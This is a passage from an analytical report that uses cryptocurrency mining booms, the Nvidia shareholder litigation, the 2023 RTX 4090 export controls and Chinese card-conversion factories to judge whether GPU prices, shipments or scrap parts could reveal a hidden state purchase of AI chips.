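In May 2017, Nvidia began selling a separate GPU for mining and booked the sales under a segment called OEM, apart from its Gaming business. In August, a Goldman Sachs analyst asked its chief executive, Jensen Huang, whether cryptocurrency explained why the quarter's revenue was about $250 million above forecast. Huang put sales of the mining GPU at roughly $150 million and claimed that it met the large majority of miners' demand. He added that there were "still small miners that buy GeForces here and there", referring to Nvidia's gaming GPUs. The exchange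 appears in *In re NVIDIA Corporation Securities Litigation* (2026), an order from the US District Court for the Northern District of California in a lawsuit that shareholders brought after the boom ended.

*In the Matter of NVIDIA Corporation* (2022), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock-market regulator, reached a different view. It found that mining was a significant factor in the growth of Nvidia's Gaming revenue, which rose 52 percent year over year in one quarter of 2017 and 25 percent in the next. Sales staff, mainly in China, had reported large increases in demand from miners. Nvidia did not tell investors about mining's role, and it paid a $5.5 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC also found that Nvidia could not track which gaming GPUs miners bought or when, and staff estimated the effect "using various assumptions".

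Nvidia generally sells through partners such as board makers. Huang told investors in 2015 that "we monitor sellout in the channel literally every day", according to the shareholders' complaint as summarised in the federal appeals court ruling *E. Ohman J:or Fonder AB v. NVIDIA Corp* (Ninth Circuit, 2023). Nvidia could learn from sellout, meaning the partners' sales, how many cards were sold, but not whether they went to miners or gamers, because both could buy the same cards.

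The shareholders accuse Nvidia of hiding how much it depended on miners. According to Law360's *Split 9th Circ. Revives Nvidia Investors' $1B Crypto Sales Suit*, they allege that almost two-thirds of its mining revenue came from gaming GPUs and was reported in the Gaming segment, and that it understated its sales to miners by over $1 billion. FinanceFeeds' *Judge Certifies Nvidia Investor Class in Crypto Mining Revenue Lawsuit* mentions an estimate in court filings of nearly $1.95 billion in total mining revenue. Two-thirds of that is about $1.3 billion, which is consistent with the alleged understatement.

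They fit much less well with the attach rate. Jon Peddie Research valued the AMD and Nvidia boards that miners bought in 2017 at $776 million and named AMD as the main beneficiary, which would put Nvidia's share under $390 million. The lawsuit also covers most of 2018, which must account for some of the gap, but by August of that year Nvidia was already forecasting no further mining revenue. Jon Peddie Research's figure should also be the larger one, because it uses board prices, which include more than the chips Nvidia sells. At least one of the estimates must be badly wrong.

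No court has settled which. The shareholders' expert, the Prysm Group, built its estimate for the lawsuit. According to Jim Hamilton's blog (2023), the appeals court majority accepted the analysis as detailed enough for the case to go ahead and noted that RBC Capital Markets had independently reached similar results. At that stage, judges assume that plausible allegations are true. The third judge dissented, holding that the shareholders had not adequately alleged that Nvidia's statements were false. The district court certified the case as a class action in March 2026, and by April the case was back before the appeals court, according to Reuters' *Nvidia shareholders hit the jackpot. They're suing anyway* (2026).

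Nvidia sold a separate product for miners and gave it its own line in the accounts. If the shareholders are right, it attracted only about a third of the spending it was meant to capture, because miners kept buying gaming GPUs. A buyer who wanted to avoid notice would have even more reason to buy gaming GPUs.

### Ethereum's public count of its miners

Outside observers could measure Ethereum mining from its blocks. Each block recorded the current difficulty of the network's puzzle, which is the number of hashes a solution takes on average. Ethereum adjusted the difficulty so that somebody solved the puzzle about every 13 seconds. Dividing the difficulty by the time between blocks gave the network's hash rate, the number of hashes all its miners made each second.

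Dividing the Ethereum network's total speed by the speed of a typical card gives a rough count of cards. The network ran at about 900 trillion hashes a second in its last weeks of mining in 2022. An RTX 3080 makes 97.88 million hashes a second, according to the figures Wilson collected, and an RTX 3060 Ti makes 60.21 million. Matching the network's speed would therefore take 9.2 million RTX 3080s or 15 million RTX 3060 Tis. *GPU Prices leading up to the Ethereum Merge* gives roughly 20 million GPUs, which works out to 45 million hashes a second per card. That is plausible for a mix that included many older cards.

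The count can help choose between the estimates of miners' purchases. At Peddie's early-2021 rate of 700,000 a quarter, miners would have bought 4.2 million cards over the six quarters of the second boom. Adding the 4.6 million boards that Dow attributed to miners between early 2015 and late 2017 gives under 9 million, less than half of the blog's figure. Using the higher estimate of 14.2 million for the second boom gives almost 19 million. The comparison is crude, since gamers mined on their own cards, some old cards had broken or become useless for mining, and specialised machines did some of the mining. Still, it suggests that Peddie's early-2021 rate is too low for the whole boom and that the higher estimate is closer.

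Wilson's count of 140,592 GPUs on the network in May 2021 can't be right, because it is a fifth of what Peddie thinks miners bought in a single quarter. It appears to be a count of "validators", who take part in the system that was to replace mining. Anyone who used it as a count of GPUs would conclude that 30,000 cards made up a fifth of all the mining in the world.

AI training has no equivalent of the hash rate. A state can train a model on gaming GPUs without publishing anything about the work, so an analyst could not check an estimate from retail data against a second estimate based on the machines' activity.

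### Did card prices follow the price of ether?

In 2021, an RTX 3080 sold for as much as $2,400, more than three times its list price, and The Economist's *Crypto-miners are probably to blame for the graphics-chip shortage* described second-hand card prices as moving "nearly in lockstep" with ether. Both rose several times over within a year, but charts of any two rising things would look alike, so the resemblance is weak evidence of a link. Wilson's study is a stricter test because it compares day-to-day changes.

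His model divides cards into two groups. In the first group, the marginal buyer is a miner, and the price is what that miner expects to earn from the card:

C = a × H × E × T

where C is the price of the card, H its hash rate, E the price of ether, T the time the miner expects to use it, and a the ether earned per unit of hash rate. Dividing by H shows that every card in this group must cost the same per unit of mining speed. If one were cheaper, miners would buy it until it wasn't. For the second group, the marginal buyer is a gamer or a video editor who values the card more than a miner does. Those cards cost more per unit of speed, and their price should ignore ether entirely.

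Wilson tested this on the StockX prices of four cards over the 90 days to 1 September 2021, estimating how much each card's price changed on a day when ether rose by 1 percent. He then repeated the analysis for the 184 days to 4 December. In the table, asterisks mark statistically significant results, and the ranges are 95 percent intervals calculated from his published test statistics.

| Card | Price per million hashes a second | Effect of a 1% rise in ether, June–September | Range | The same, June–December |
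|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3080 | $16.97 | 0.22%* | 0.07 to 0.37 | 0.15%* |
| RTX 3060 Ti | $17.05 | 0.19%* | 0.00 to 0.37 | 0.03% |
| RTX 3070 | $17.85 | 0.05% | –0.15 to 0.26 | 0.03% |
| RTX 3090 | $19.05 | 0.08% | –0.04 to 0.21 | 0.04% |

The results match his prediction. Prices of the two cards that were cheapest for miners responded to ether, while prices of the other two showed no measurable response. If price movements reveal who is buying, the same comparison across card models might help identify AI demand.

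But the evidence is weaker than it looks. The ranges overlap a great deal, and the one for the RTX 3070 includes the effect that Wilson found for the RTX 3080. Ninety days were too few to tell, so his insignificant result for the RTX 3070 does not show that gamers set its price. The RTX 3070 also cost only 5 percent more per unit of speed than the RTX 3080. The mining income he lists for the RTX 3060 Ti, $5.55 a day, is oddly low, about a quarter less per hash than for the other three cards. If that figure were correct, the card would have been a bad buy for miners, and sorting the cards by price per hash would have put it in the wrong group.

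The size of the effect is a bigger problem for the model. C is proportional to E, so a 1 percent rise in ether should raise the price of a mining card by 1 percent. Wilson found a rise of about 0.2 percent. Miners may have doubted that each day's ether price would last, and StockX's daily averages may lag behind ether. A simpler explanation is that miners expected to resell their cards to gamers, so part of the price reflected what gamers would pay and only the rest moved with ether.

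Ether also explains very little of the day-to-day movement in card prices. The adjusted R², the share of the variation that a model accounts for, was 0.077 for the RTX 3080 in the first 90 days and 0.037 over the longer period. Subtracting ether's influence from the card's price would therefore leave more than nine-tenths of the variation, including the effects of bots, new deliveries, holidays, thin trading and perhaps a hidden buyer.

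The link between ether and card prices had weakened by December. The table understates the change since September because its longer period includes the first 90 days. If ether was about equally volatile throughout, the effect between September and December works out to only about 0.09 for the RTX 3080 and about zero for the RTX 3060 Ti. Wilson connects this with Ethereum's announced plan to end GPU mining in the first half of 2022. Miners with fewer months left to earn would care less about the price of ether, and gamers would have had more influence on card prices. An alarm calibrated on that summer's data would therefore have been inaccurate by winter.

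### One AMD card in three countries

Torres-González (2025), in *Analyzing the correlation between the cryptocurrency market and the computational market*, studied the same question for a different card, AMD's RX 6700 XT. The data are daily Amazon prices for one version of the card in the United States, Germany and Japan from April 2021 to April 2022. These are asking prices, whereas Wilson's are prices that buyers paid.

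He concludes that card prices and ether prices had a stable long-run relationship in all three countries. A 1 percent rise in the price of ether went with a rise in the card's price of 0.31 percent in the United States, 0.33 percent in Germany and 0.60 percent in Japan.

The claim rests on a test for cointegration. Many prices wander without returning to a fixed level, and two such series can seem related for months by chance. They are cointegrated if a fixed combination of the two, such as the difference between them, does not wander. The test applies only if each series wanders on its own.

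Torres-González first checked for this with a unit-root test, in which a more negative result is stronger evidence that a series does not wander. Ether's result was –2.27, short of the –2.87 threshold, so the test did not rule out wandering.

| Country | Average price | Unit-root result (threshold –3.42) | Does the price wander? | Cointegration result | Effect of ether on the same day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
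| United States | $998 | –2.54 | Yes | –3.20 | 0.01% |
| Germany | $1,133 | –4.45 | No | –5.40 | –0.13% |
| Japan | $880 | –3.48 | No, but barely | –4.75 | –0.04% |

German and Japanese card prices were stationary, meaning they fluctuated around a stable level, so they cannot be cointegrated with ether prices in the ordinary sense. The strong cointegration results for those two countries may reflect only that stability.

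For the United States, the remaining country, Torres-González compares a test statistic of –3.20 with –2.87, the ordinary threshold for a single series. But he is testing the differences that remain after fitting one price to the other, and the fitting makes them look steadier than they are. The standard tables therefore set a stricter threshold for cointegration, about –3.34, or –3.78 when the fitted relationship includes a time trend, as his does. The American result meets neither threshold, so his tests give no good evidence of a long-run link in any of the three countries.

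In the short run, too, ether had no significant same-day effect on the card's price in any country, and the estimated effect was negative in two. The study therefore does not confirm Wilson's finding, though a link may well have existed. A year of one product's Amazon listings could easily miss it, since some sellers leave a price unchanged for weeks.

Both studies relate card prices to the price of ether. Miners will pay more for a card when ether rises, but neither study counts the cards they bought, so neither can be used to estimate how a purchase of 30,000 cards would affect prices.

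### Working back from the doubling

The shipment estimates allow a rough calculation of demand elasticity. In early 2021, resale prices were about twice the list price. If miners caused the entire doubling by taking 25 percent of midrange and high-end boards, and supply was fixed, the fixed-supply price formula gives an elasticity of about 0.4, at the low end of what one would expect. With that elasticity, buying 30,000 of the 200,000 cards of a single top model would raise its price by about 48 percent. Spread over all 2.8 million midrange and high-end boards, the same purchase would raise prices by under 3 percent (own calculation).

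These figures probably overstate how much each card bought by miners raised prices, because other buyers also wanted more cards. Board shipments rose 24.4 percent, from about 9.5 million in the first quarter of 2020 to 11.8 million in the first quarter of 2021. If miners took 700,000 of the 2021 boards, as Peddie estimates, everyone else still received 11.1 million, 17 percent more than the 2020 total, yet prices doubled. Even if miners took 2.4 million, everyone else received about as many boards as were shipped in the 2020 quarter. Demand from other buyers must therefore have grown a lot and caused part of the doubling, though nobody has measured how much. If miners took more boards than Peddie estimates, the effect of each card on the price was smaller still.

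### How prices fell

The bust after each boom helped show who had been buying. In the Nvidia case, miners stopped buying gaming GPUs when mining became too expensive, and Nvidia's revenue forecast dropped to 7 percent below the previous year's. The appeals court majority took this as confirmation that the shareholders' estimate was essentially correct.

Graphics card prices fell slowly in 2018. The cryptocurrency market weakened in the spring. In August, Nvidia acknowledged that miners had bought many of its gaming GPUs, and its inventory of them had grown by more than 36 percent. In November, its finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that card prices had taken longer than expected to return to normal and that old stock was still selling slowly. Torres-González calculated that card prices return to their normal relationship with the price of ether within one to two weeks, but the events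 of 2018 suggest that it takes several months, at least when warehouses are full of cards that sellers bought at boom prices.

GPU prices fell faster in 2022. *The crash in crypto prices may be good news* (Gordon, 2022) reports that an index of GPU prices dropped by 40 percent between December 2021 and April 2022, and that prices fell by an average of another 15 percent in May. Together, these amount to a fall of about half in five or six months, although the two figures come from different sources. By mid-June, ether had lost 72 percent of its value since the start of the year. On 15 September, Ethereum ended mining on graphics cards. Resale prices fell further, although Nvidia was also about to release its next generation of cards, which normally lowers the price of the old one.

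Shipments kept falling after that. AleksandarK, in *JPR*, reports from Jon Peddie Research's figures that about 6.3 million boards shipped in the first quarter of 2023, 38.2 percent fewer than a year earlier. That is a drop of about 3.9 million boards for the quarter, more than any estimate of what miners had been buying. Gamers who had bought a card during the pandemic did not need another, and shops had old stock to clear, so the drop can only be an upper limit on how much miners' purchases fell.

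A covert buildup would probably not leave the trail that mining did. Miners bought cards for profit, so when mining stopped being profitable they stopped buying and sold their cards, and the surge of used cards showed where the missing ones had gone. A state that wants the computing power would keep its cards. Prices would ease once it stopped buying, but the change would be small because only 30,000 cards would return to normal trade, and there would be no surge in second-hand sales to confirm an analyst's suspicion.

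### Miners' purchases beside 30,000 cards

| Estimate of miners' purchases | Cards | 30,000 cards as a share | Time miners took to buy 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jon Peddie Research, all of 2017 | 3 million | 1% | 3.7 days |
| Peddie, first quarter of 2021 | 700,000 | 4.3% | 3.9 days |
| Tom's Hardware, late 2020 to early 2022 | 14.2 million | 0.2% | 1.2 days |

On any of these estimates, miners bought 30,000 cards, enough for the whole stockpile, in less than four days, and they kept up that pace for months. A state that bought its 30,000 during either boom would have added about 4 percent to one quarter's mining demand on the lowest estimate, and little more than 1 percent on the highest. The estimates range from 700,000 to 2.4 million cards a quarter, a gap more than fifty times the size of the stockpile.

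A purchase of 30,000 cards should stand out more outside a boom, when there is less competition for cards. But the mining booms don't show how much more, because every purchase that analysts detected in them was at least twenty times larger. Analysts also had the public hash rate and coin price to help them.

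## What happened to the RTX 4090 in China in 2023 and 2024?

The RTX 4090 sold out across much of China in October 2023, about a year after Ethereum ended mining on graphics cards. This time people suspected speculators and AI companies, so the episode is closer than the mining booms to what an observer of a covert buildup would face. But a public US government announcement set it off, so everyone knew the likely cause. The workshops that rebuilt the cards for AI were also not very secretive, since a visitor to one posted photographs online.

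### What the rule restricted, and when

On 17 October 2023, the US government announced tighter controls on exports of AI chips. In a filing to the SEC that day, Nvidia (2023) named seven products that would need a licence for export to China and several other countries, including Saudi Arabia and Vietnam. The RTX 4090 was the only gaming GPU among them.

*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a Bureau of Industry and Security rule, created an exception called Notified Advanced Computing for gaming GPUs above the TPP threshold of 4,800, though news reports called the rule a ban. An exporter with a written purchase order could notify the bureau, which had 25 days to review the sale with other agencies, and could ship if nobody objected. Military buyers did not qualify. Owners of cards already in China could resell them there without notifying the bureau.

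The hardware journalist Jarred Walton wrote that exporters faced a presumption of denial, but the rule applies that presumption to ordinary licence applications for China, not to notifications. A reader commenting under Tom's Hardware's *China Prices for RTX 4090 Cards Double a Month Before US Sanctions* quoted the relevant note and complained that wrong reports of a ban were causing the panic buying. The complaint was reasonable, because buyers act on what they think a rule says. Nvidia removed the card from its Chinese website anyway.

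The start date also confused people. The rule took effect on 17 November, but on 23 October the government told Nvidia that part of it applied at once. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023) reported that this part covered only data-centre chips. Nvidia disclosed the change in its *Form 8-K* (2023) of 24 October, which did not list the RTX 4090. TechSpot's *Nvidia RTX 4090 looks to have escaped China ban* took this as a good sign for gamers, while Tom's Hardware's *US Govt Speeds Up Export Restrictions for Nvidia's GPUs* called the card's position unclear. 3DTested's *Nvidia RTX 4090 Subject to China Export Restrictions Starting November 17* (2023) later reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the card was still covered, which agrees with the rule's text.

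For thirty days after the 2023 announcement, anyone could legally ship RTX 4090s to China, and traders expected the shipments to stop soon. The bureau knew the risk of such a gap. It defended the short notice it gave for its 2022 controls by writing that a six-month delay would have let Chinese users stockpile.

### What the October prices measured

The RTX 4090 had launched in China a year earlier at 12,999 yuan, about $1,780. Within three days of the announcement, reported prices ranged from 15,000 yuan to nearly 50,000, partly because reporters used different sources. Cao, in *Tech war*, and Zheng and Fan (2023), in *Nvidia RTX 4090 GPUs Sell Out, Prices Soar*, asked traders in electronics markets and also looked at online shops. TechCentral (2023) carried a Bloomberg report on Taobao prices, and Li, of the trade site JW Insights, checked JD.com. The table adds a later price from Tom's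 Hardware's *Sidestepping GPU ban, Chinese factories dismantle and transform Nvidia RTX 4090*. Prices reported only in dollars are converted at the October exchange rate.

| Date | Price in yuan | Above launch price | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 October | 15,000 | 15% | Price according to merchants in a Shanghai electronics market (Cao) |
| 19 October | 20,000 | 54% | Price according to vendors at Huaqiangbei, Shenzhen's electronics market (Zheng and Fan) |
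| 19 October | 16,500 to 29,999 | 27% to 131% | Asking prices on e-commerce platforms (Zheng and Fan) |
| 19 October | about 40,000 to 50,000 | 208% to 285% | Asking prices at some third-party online stores (Cao) |
| 20 October | up to 29,000 | up to 123% | Highest asking price on Taobao (TechCentral) |
| 20 October | mostly over 20,000 | over 54% | The few offers left on JD.com (Li) |
| 20 October | up to nearly 50,000 | up to 285% | Asking prices of some sellers who still had stock (Li) |
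| Late November | over 19,700 | over 52% | General price in China, source not given (Tom's Hardware) |

The Shenzhen and Shanghai prices are fairly consistent. Vendors told Zheng and Fan that the price had risen 20 percent in one day, which implies a Shenzhen price of about 16,700 yuan on 18 October, not far above what merchants in Shanghai reported for that day. Li repeated the story a day later but described the 20 percent as a rise over the week. If that were right, the card would have cost 16,700 yuan before the announcement, and more than a third of the increase over the launch price would have been unrelated to the new rule. An analyst working from second-hand reports could easily use the wrong starting price.

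The online figures are asking prices, and nobody recorded what buyers paid. Merchants told Zheng and Fan that the retail price had "more than doubled", which fits only the highest asking prices. The figures near 50,000 yuan may be placeholders, or may come from sellers who had only a few cards.

The cheapest sellers had also left the market, which is another reason for caution. Cao reported that by 19 October, Nvidia had removed the card from its official store on JD.com, and Asus, MSI and the Shenzhen board maker Colorful had pulled theirs from their own online shops. Those shops normally sell close to the list price. Without them, the lowest visible price was a reseller's, so it would have jumped even if no reseller had raised a price that week.

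The traders' range of 15,000 to 20,000 yuan is the best available estimate of the street price in the first days, and the late-November price was at the top of that range. A rise of about 50% is large, but much smaller than the doubling or quadrupling reported in headlines.

### Hoarding, AI buyers or Nvidia?

Vendors in Shanghai and Shenzhen told Zheng and Fan that demand had not jumped and that people were holding cards back to sell later at a higher price. Some merchants called this a gamble because the price might fall if Washington lifted the curbs.

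The RTX 4090's price in China rose by about half within two days, while exports were still legal and no shipment had yet been stopped. Neither gamers nor AI companies suddenly needed more cards that week, but people now expected to be able to buy fewer of them in December.

An analyst who missed the announcement and applied the price formula for a fixed supply would have inferred a large hidden purchase. With a demand elasticity between 0.5 and 2, a 54 percent price rise implies that someone had bought 19 to 58 percent of a normal quarter's cards, or roughly 8,000 to 23,000 cards on the assumed sales of 40,000 a quarter for one large country. The analyst would have reported a purchase about the size of a covert buildup when traders were mostly holding back stock they already had.

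AI demand may still have been behind the hoarding. Traders hold cards back only if they expect someone to pay more later, and AI companies were obvious buyers. On 23 October they lost legal access to the A800 and H800, the data-centre chips Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier controls. Data Center Dynamics reported that big Chinese cloud companies were thought to have stockpiled as many Nvidia GPUs as they could beforehand, so the companies left short were probably smaller ones.

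The number of conversions gives a rough idea of how much AI buyers could have raised the price. One factory reportedly rebuilt about 5,000 gaming GPUs for AI in November and December. That is 12.5 percent of the assumed quarterly sales, which under the formula is enough to raise the price by 4 to 25 percent. Other factories would add to this, but the conversions can't have directly caused the October jump, which came before most of the reported ones. Tom's Hardware's article on the conversions claimed that AI farms were not buying up consumer cards, which is hard to reconcile with the pallets of RTX 4090s it described.

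A third explanation is that Nvidia was steering cards to China. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA is Rushing GeForce RTX 4090 Orders to China Before Export Restrictions* (2023) reported on 1 November that board makers were working at full capacity to fill Chinese orders before the deadline. The claim started as a rumour, and neither Nvidia nor the board makers seem to have published shipment figures that would confirm or refute it. If the claim is true, it could explain why cards became scarce everywhere else, but it makes the Chinese price harder to explain, because extra deliveries should have lowered that price.

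Each of these explanations is probably partly right for different weeks. Hoarding best fits the first days, extra shipments may have eased the shortage over the following month, and AI buyers then helped keep the price up after 17 November, when legal supply dried up. No published data separate the three effects.

### What happened outside China

Before the announcement, Tom's Hardware had noticed that board makers' RTX 4090s cost about $50 more in the United States than a month earlier, with similar increases in Europe. In the weeks after the announcement, the cheapest RTX 4090 on Newegg, a large online retailer, was $1,999 and the next cheapest was $2,249, according to PC Gamer's *RTX 4090s reportedly being stockpiled as China ban looms*. The list price was $1,599. Nvidia's own store had sold out.

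PC Gamer blamed a rush to buy cards for China and described photographs, which it could not verify, of Vietnamese traders with piles of them. Traders had an incentive, because a card sold for 20,000 yuan ($2,735) in Shenzhen brought $1,136 more than the American list price and $736 more than the raised Newegg price, before shipping and tax. *This might be why the RTX 4090 is getting so expensive* (Digital Trends) and *Special Chinese Factories are Dismantling NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090 Graphics Cards* (AleksandarK) pointed to the stock that Nvidia had reportedly moved to China.

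The 25 percent price rise in the US is about what the price formula gives for a hidden purchase of 30,000 top cards worldwide, if buyers and sellers barely react to price. So an observer in New York saw roughly what a covert buildup might look like from abroad, except that the cause was in the news.

The American spike was also short. By the late-November sales, the cheapest RTX 4090 was $1,669.99, 4 percent above list, while European prices were still 17 percent over. A holiday discount on one model could account for some of that drop. The Chinese price was still about 50 percent above its launch level, because the rule now kept traders from legally closing the gap.

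### Which other cards rose?

Comparing different cards may help show who was buying. A gamer who can't get an RTX 4090 takes the next fastest card for games. An AI developer mainly needs memory, so an older card will do if it has enough.

The price of the RTX 4080, Nvidia's next model down, also rose, probably because gamers were buying it instead or traders expected them to. Zheng and Fan found that its price rose less than the RTX 4090's, and they expected a long shortage to push demand towards other models.

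AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX and XT sold in China faster than the company and its partners could supply them, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD's RX 7900 Series Enjoys Sales Increase in China* (2023), which expected the shortage to last through much of the first quarter of 2024. AI demand is an unlikely reason, because most AI software runs best on Nvidia cards. TechPowerUp attributes the shortage to buyers' fear that Washington would restrict AMD's cards next, and to very few new cards reaching Chinese board makers. Rumours may have raised prices elsewhere too. After reading that the RX 7900 XTX had been added to the ban, a Tom's Hardware reader bought one for $989 in late November and found it on Amazon for $1,189 to $1,300 the next day, though the end of a Black Friday discount could also explain the increase.

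The RTX 3090 is the best evidence of AI demand, because it was a generation old and slower in games than newer cards but has the same 24 GB of memory as the RTX 4090. Tom's Hardware reported that its price in China had risen 40 percent, to $986. That is still far below its $1,499 launch price, so the increase must be measured from clearance or second-hand prices. Harper's *Desperate Chinese factories repurpose last-gen RTX 3090 GPUs into AI accelerators* then reported that factories were converting this card as well, and noted that some AI models need memory more than speed. Harper also wrote that the card was on the banned list, but Nvidia's filing does not name it, and the rule exempts gaming GPUs with a TPP below 4,800, including the RTX 3090.

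A price rise in an old card with plenty of memory is therefore more suspicious than one in the newest gaming flagship. But the evidence here is one price, with no stated starting date or source.

### How long did the premium last?

On 28 December 2023, Nvidia replaced the RTX 4090 in China with the RTX 4090D, which had a TPP just under 4,800. It cost 12,999 yuan, the same as the original at launch, and an Nvidia spokesperson said it was 5 percent slower in games, according to *Nvidia launches new gaming chip for China*. 3DTested's *Nvidia's cut-down model of its fastest gaming GPU launches Dec 28* adds that owners could not overclock it (run it faster than its rated speed).

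The RTX 4090D's performance loss is a little larger for AI. Matching the total processing performance (TPP) of 30,000 RTX 4090s takes at least 33,000 RTX 4090Ds (own calculation). Buying the extra cards would be a small inconvenience for a state, and Nvidia could sell the RTX 4090D in China without a licence.

The RTX 4090D still sold above its list price, although a legal card almost as good as the original should have ended most of the premium. In April 2024, Chinese online shops were selling two models for 14,999 and 15,999 yuan, 15 and 23 percent above list, according to TechNode's *MSI launches new Nvidia RTX 4090D graphics card for Chinese market* (2024). Board makers often charge more than list for their own versions even when there is no shortage, so scarcity accounts for only part of the markup.

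There is less published data on Chinese prices after this point. The markup on the best gaming GPU sold in ordinary Chinese shops fell from about 50 percent in late November to about 20 percent in April, but those figures are for two different cards. It is unclear how much the original RTX 4090 cost in China during the rest of 2024, when sellers could draw only on old stock and smuggled cards. Daily prices saved from Xianyu or Taobao might show this, but nobody seems to have published them.

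### How factories turned gaming GPUs into server cards

An RTX 4090 works for AI without modification, but its cooler makes it awkward to use in a server. Board makers give it a huge cooler with open fans, which can take up four expansion slots. The fans blow hot air around inside the case, so several cards side by side heat each other. A blower cooler uses one fan to push air through a closed shell and out the end of the card. It is louder, but the card takes up only two slots.

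Manli, MSI and AFOX made a few RTX 4090s with blower coolers, which were hard to find even before the rule. Chinese workshops therefore began to make their own in three steps:

1. Workers take off the cooler and remove the graphics chip, called AD102, and the memory chips from the original circuit board.
2. They solder the chips onto a compact board made for the purpose.
3. They fit a two-slot blower cooler.

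A converted card keeps the same chip and memory, so the connections between cards remain slow. Data Center Dynamics' *Chinese factories repurposing Nvidia gaming chips for AI to bypass sanctions* reported that gaming GPUs are also worse at the high-precision calculations used to train large language models.

Conversion mainly saves space. A server with room for eight two-slot cards can hold eight converted cards but only four of the bulkiest originals. A stockpile of 30,000 cards would need 3,750 such servers if converted, or 7,500 if all were the bulkiest originals.

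The first public evidence came from a user of Tieba, Baidu's discussion forum, who visited one of the factories and posted pictures in November 2023. They showed pallets of cards from Gainward and Palit, and others from Asus, Colorful, Zotac and Gigabyte. Wccftech's *Chinese factories dismantling thousands of NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090 gaming GPUs* reports several hundred Palit cards in a single picture. It also puts RTX 4090 prices close to $10,000. No other report gives a price near that, so the article's other estimates deserve less trust.

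The factory had reportedly received its cards before the rule took effect. A Tom's Hardware reader pointed out that rebuilding cards already in the country broke no export limit, so "sidestepping the ban" is the wrong description. The rule's text supports this point, at least for non-military customers.

The only figures come from the Financial Times. TrendForce's *Chinese Companies Reportedly Disassembling NVIDIA Gaming Cards for AI Development* (2024) relays the newspaper's 10 January 2024 report that one factory manager's workers took apart more than 4,000 Nvidia gaming GPUs in December, over four times the November number of about 1,000. Across the trade, factories and workshops were stripping thousands of cards a month. According to Tom's Hardware's *Single Chinese factory reportedly repurposed over 4,000 Nvidia RTX gaming cards*, the managers said their main customers were public enterprises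 and small AI labs that had not stockpiled enough data-centre chips before October. The summary doesn't make clear whether "public enterprises" means state-owned firms or companies listed on a stock exchange.

Several outlets repeated these numbers, which can make them look better supported than they are. China Economic Review's *Chinese companies are repurposing chips for AI* attributes them to two factory managers and two chip buyers. The 4,000 figure comes from one manager, who may have wanted to impress customers. The Tieba photographs are independent evidence that the trade existed, but they are weak evidence of its size.

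If the manager was right, the factory was working at a scale that matters for an AI agreement. Four thousand RTX 4090s have the TPP of about 1,340 H100s. At the December pace, the factory took about nine hours to convert enough cards to cross the 16 H100-equivalent threshold in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, and would have taken seven and a half months to convert a stockpile of 30,000.

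The same factory was testing batches of the RTX 4090D in January. According to the Financial Times, Nvidia's changes might have made the card too weak to train large language models. That seems doubtful if speed is the only difference, because a buyer could make up for a 9 percent loss with a few more cards. The test results do not seem to be public.

### From the RTX 4090 to the RTX 5090

When Nvidia's next flagship, the RTX 5090, arrived in 2025, the conversion trade moved on to it. TechRadar's *Watch how Chinese are converting thousands of Geforce RTX 5090 cards* describes a video on the Chinese site Bilibili that circulated that summer. In it, robotic arms remove the graphics chip and memory, other machines place them on new two-slot boards and solder them, and an inspection system checks the result. The new board's power connector is at the end of the card, where server cables can reach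 it.

The video shows shelves full of ordinary RTX 5090s, although US rules did not allow their export to China. TechRadar gives no count, and the "thousands" in its headline is an estimate based on the footage. The video is also partly an advertisement, since it was made by, or with the help of, a company that sells converted cards. Still, it shows automated equipment that a factory wouldn't install to rebuild a few dozen cards, so it is better evidence of a lasting business than the pallets of 2023 were.

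No public count of RTX 5090 conversions exists for 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear whether the trade has grown since. A lack of new reports is only weak evidence that it shrank, because websites are less likely to cover the same process a third time.

In 2023, traders could legally import RTX 4090s into China for a month, and much of the price effect showed up there. The RTX 5090s used in China must have come from shops or distributors in other countries, where the buying would have slightly raised prices that were already high for other reasons. Somebody watching those shops would have had no way to tell that the cards were going into Chinese servers. The video shows this directly, although its numbers are unreliable.

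### Do stripped boards point to AI use better than prices do?

Every conversion leaves behind a circuit board without its main chips and a large cooler that fits nothing else. Tom's Hardware reported that in November 2023 factories were selling off these parts on China's second-hand markets, sometimes for less than $50.

These leftovers have far fewer possible explanations than a price rise. Gamers, miners and traders hoarding cards for resale all keep them whole. Repair shops strip dead cards for parts, but not by the hundred. If a second-hand site suddenly offers hundreds of bare boards for the same expensive model, somebody is almost certainly moving the chips onto other boards. The buyers of the rebuilt cards could be rendering studios or universities running simulations, but they are most likely AI companies.

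Buying slowly also doesn't hide the leftover parts. A purchase of 30,000 cards spread over eight quarters, too slow to stand out in prices, is still 1,250 cards a month. Suppose repairers normally list 20 bare boards of that model a month, and the conversion factory sells one in ten of its own. Listings would rise from 20 to 145 a month for two years. The 20 and the one in ten are invented, but the rise would still stand out with most plausible values.

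Unlike price data, a discarded board may also be traceable. It carries the maker's brand and often a serial number, so a cooperative maker might be able to look up which distributor received it.

Leftover parts appear later than price changes. Chinese prices moved within a day of the announcement, while the first photographs of a conversion factory appeared about five weeks after it and the first count after twelve. Leftover parts also don't show who owns the finished cards or whether a state is hiding anything. The conversions of 2023 were ordinary business, and an analyst who treated every stripped board as a treaty violation would have wrongly accused a number of small AI labs.

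The bigger weakness of scrap as a signal is that a careful state could avoid leaving any. If it had the floor space, it could skip conversion and mount the cards on open frames, as miners did. It could also buy blower cards from the few companies that make them. If it did convert cards, it could destroy the scrap. At $50 a set, destroying the boards and coolers from 30,000 RTX 4090s would mean giving up at most $1.5 million, about 3 percent of the cards' launch price. If each set weighs 1.5 kilograms, which is a guess, the total would be 45 tonnes, or about two lorry loads for a scrapyard.

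## Has market data ever exposed a state buyer?

The 2023 conversion factories sold to public enterprises and small AI labs, and nobody showed that a state was hiding anything. The closest case of a state-controlled buyer in a graphics card shortage is Russia in 2017. Outsiders saw that shortage clearly but blamed miners, until a state-controlled bank said it had bought the cards. Soviet wheat buying in 1972 and Chinese imports of medical supplies in 2020 are useful comparisons because governments keep far better records of trade in wheat and masks than in graphics cards.

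### The Russian shortage of 2017

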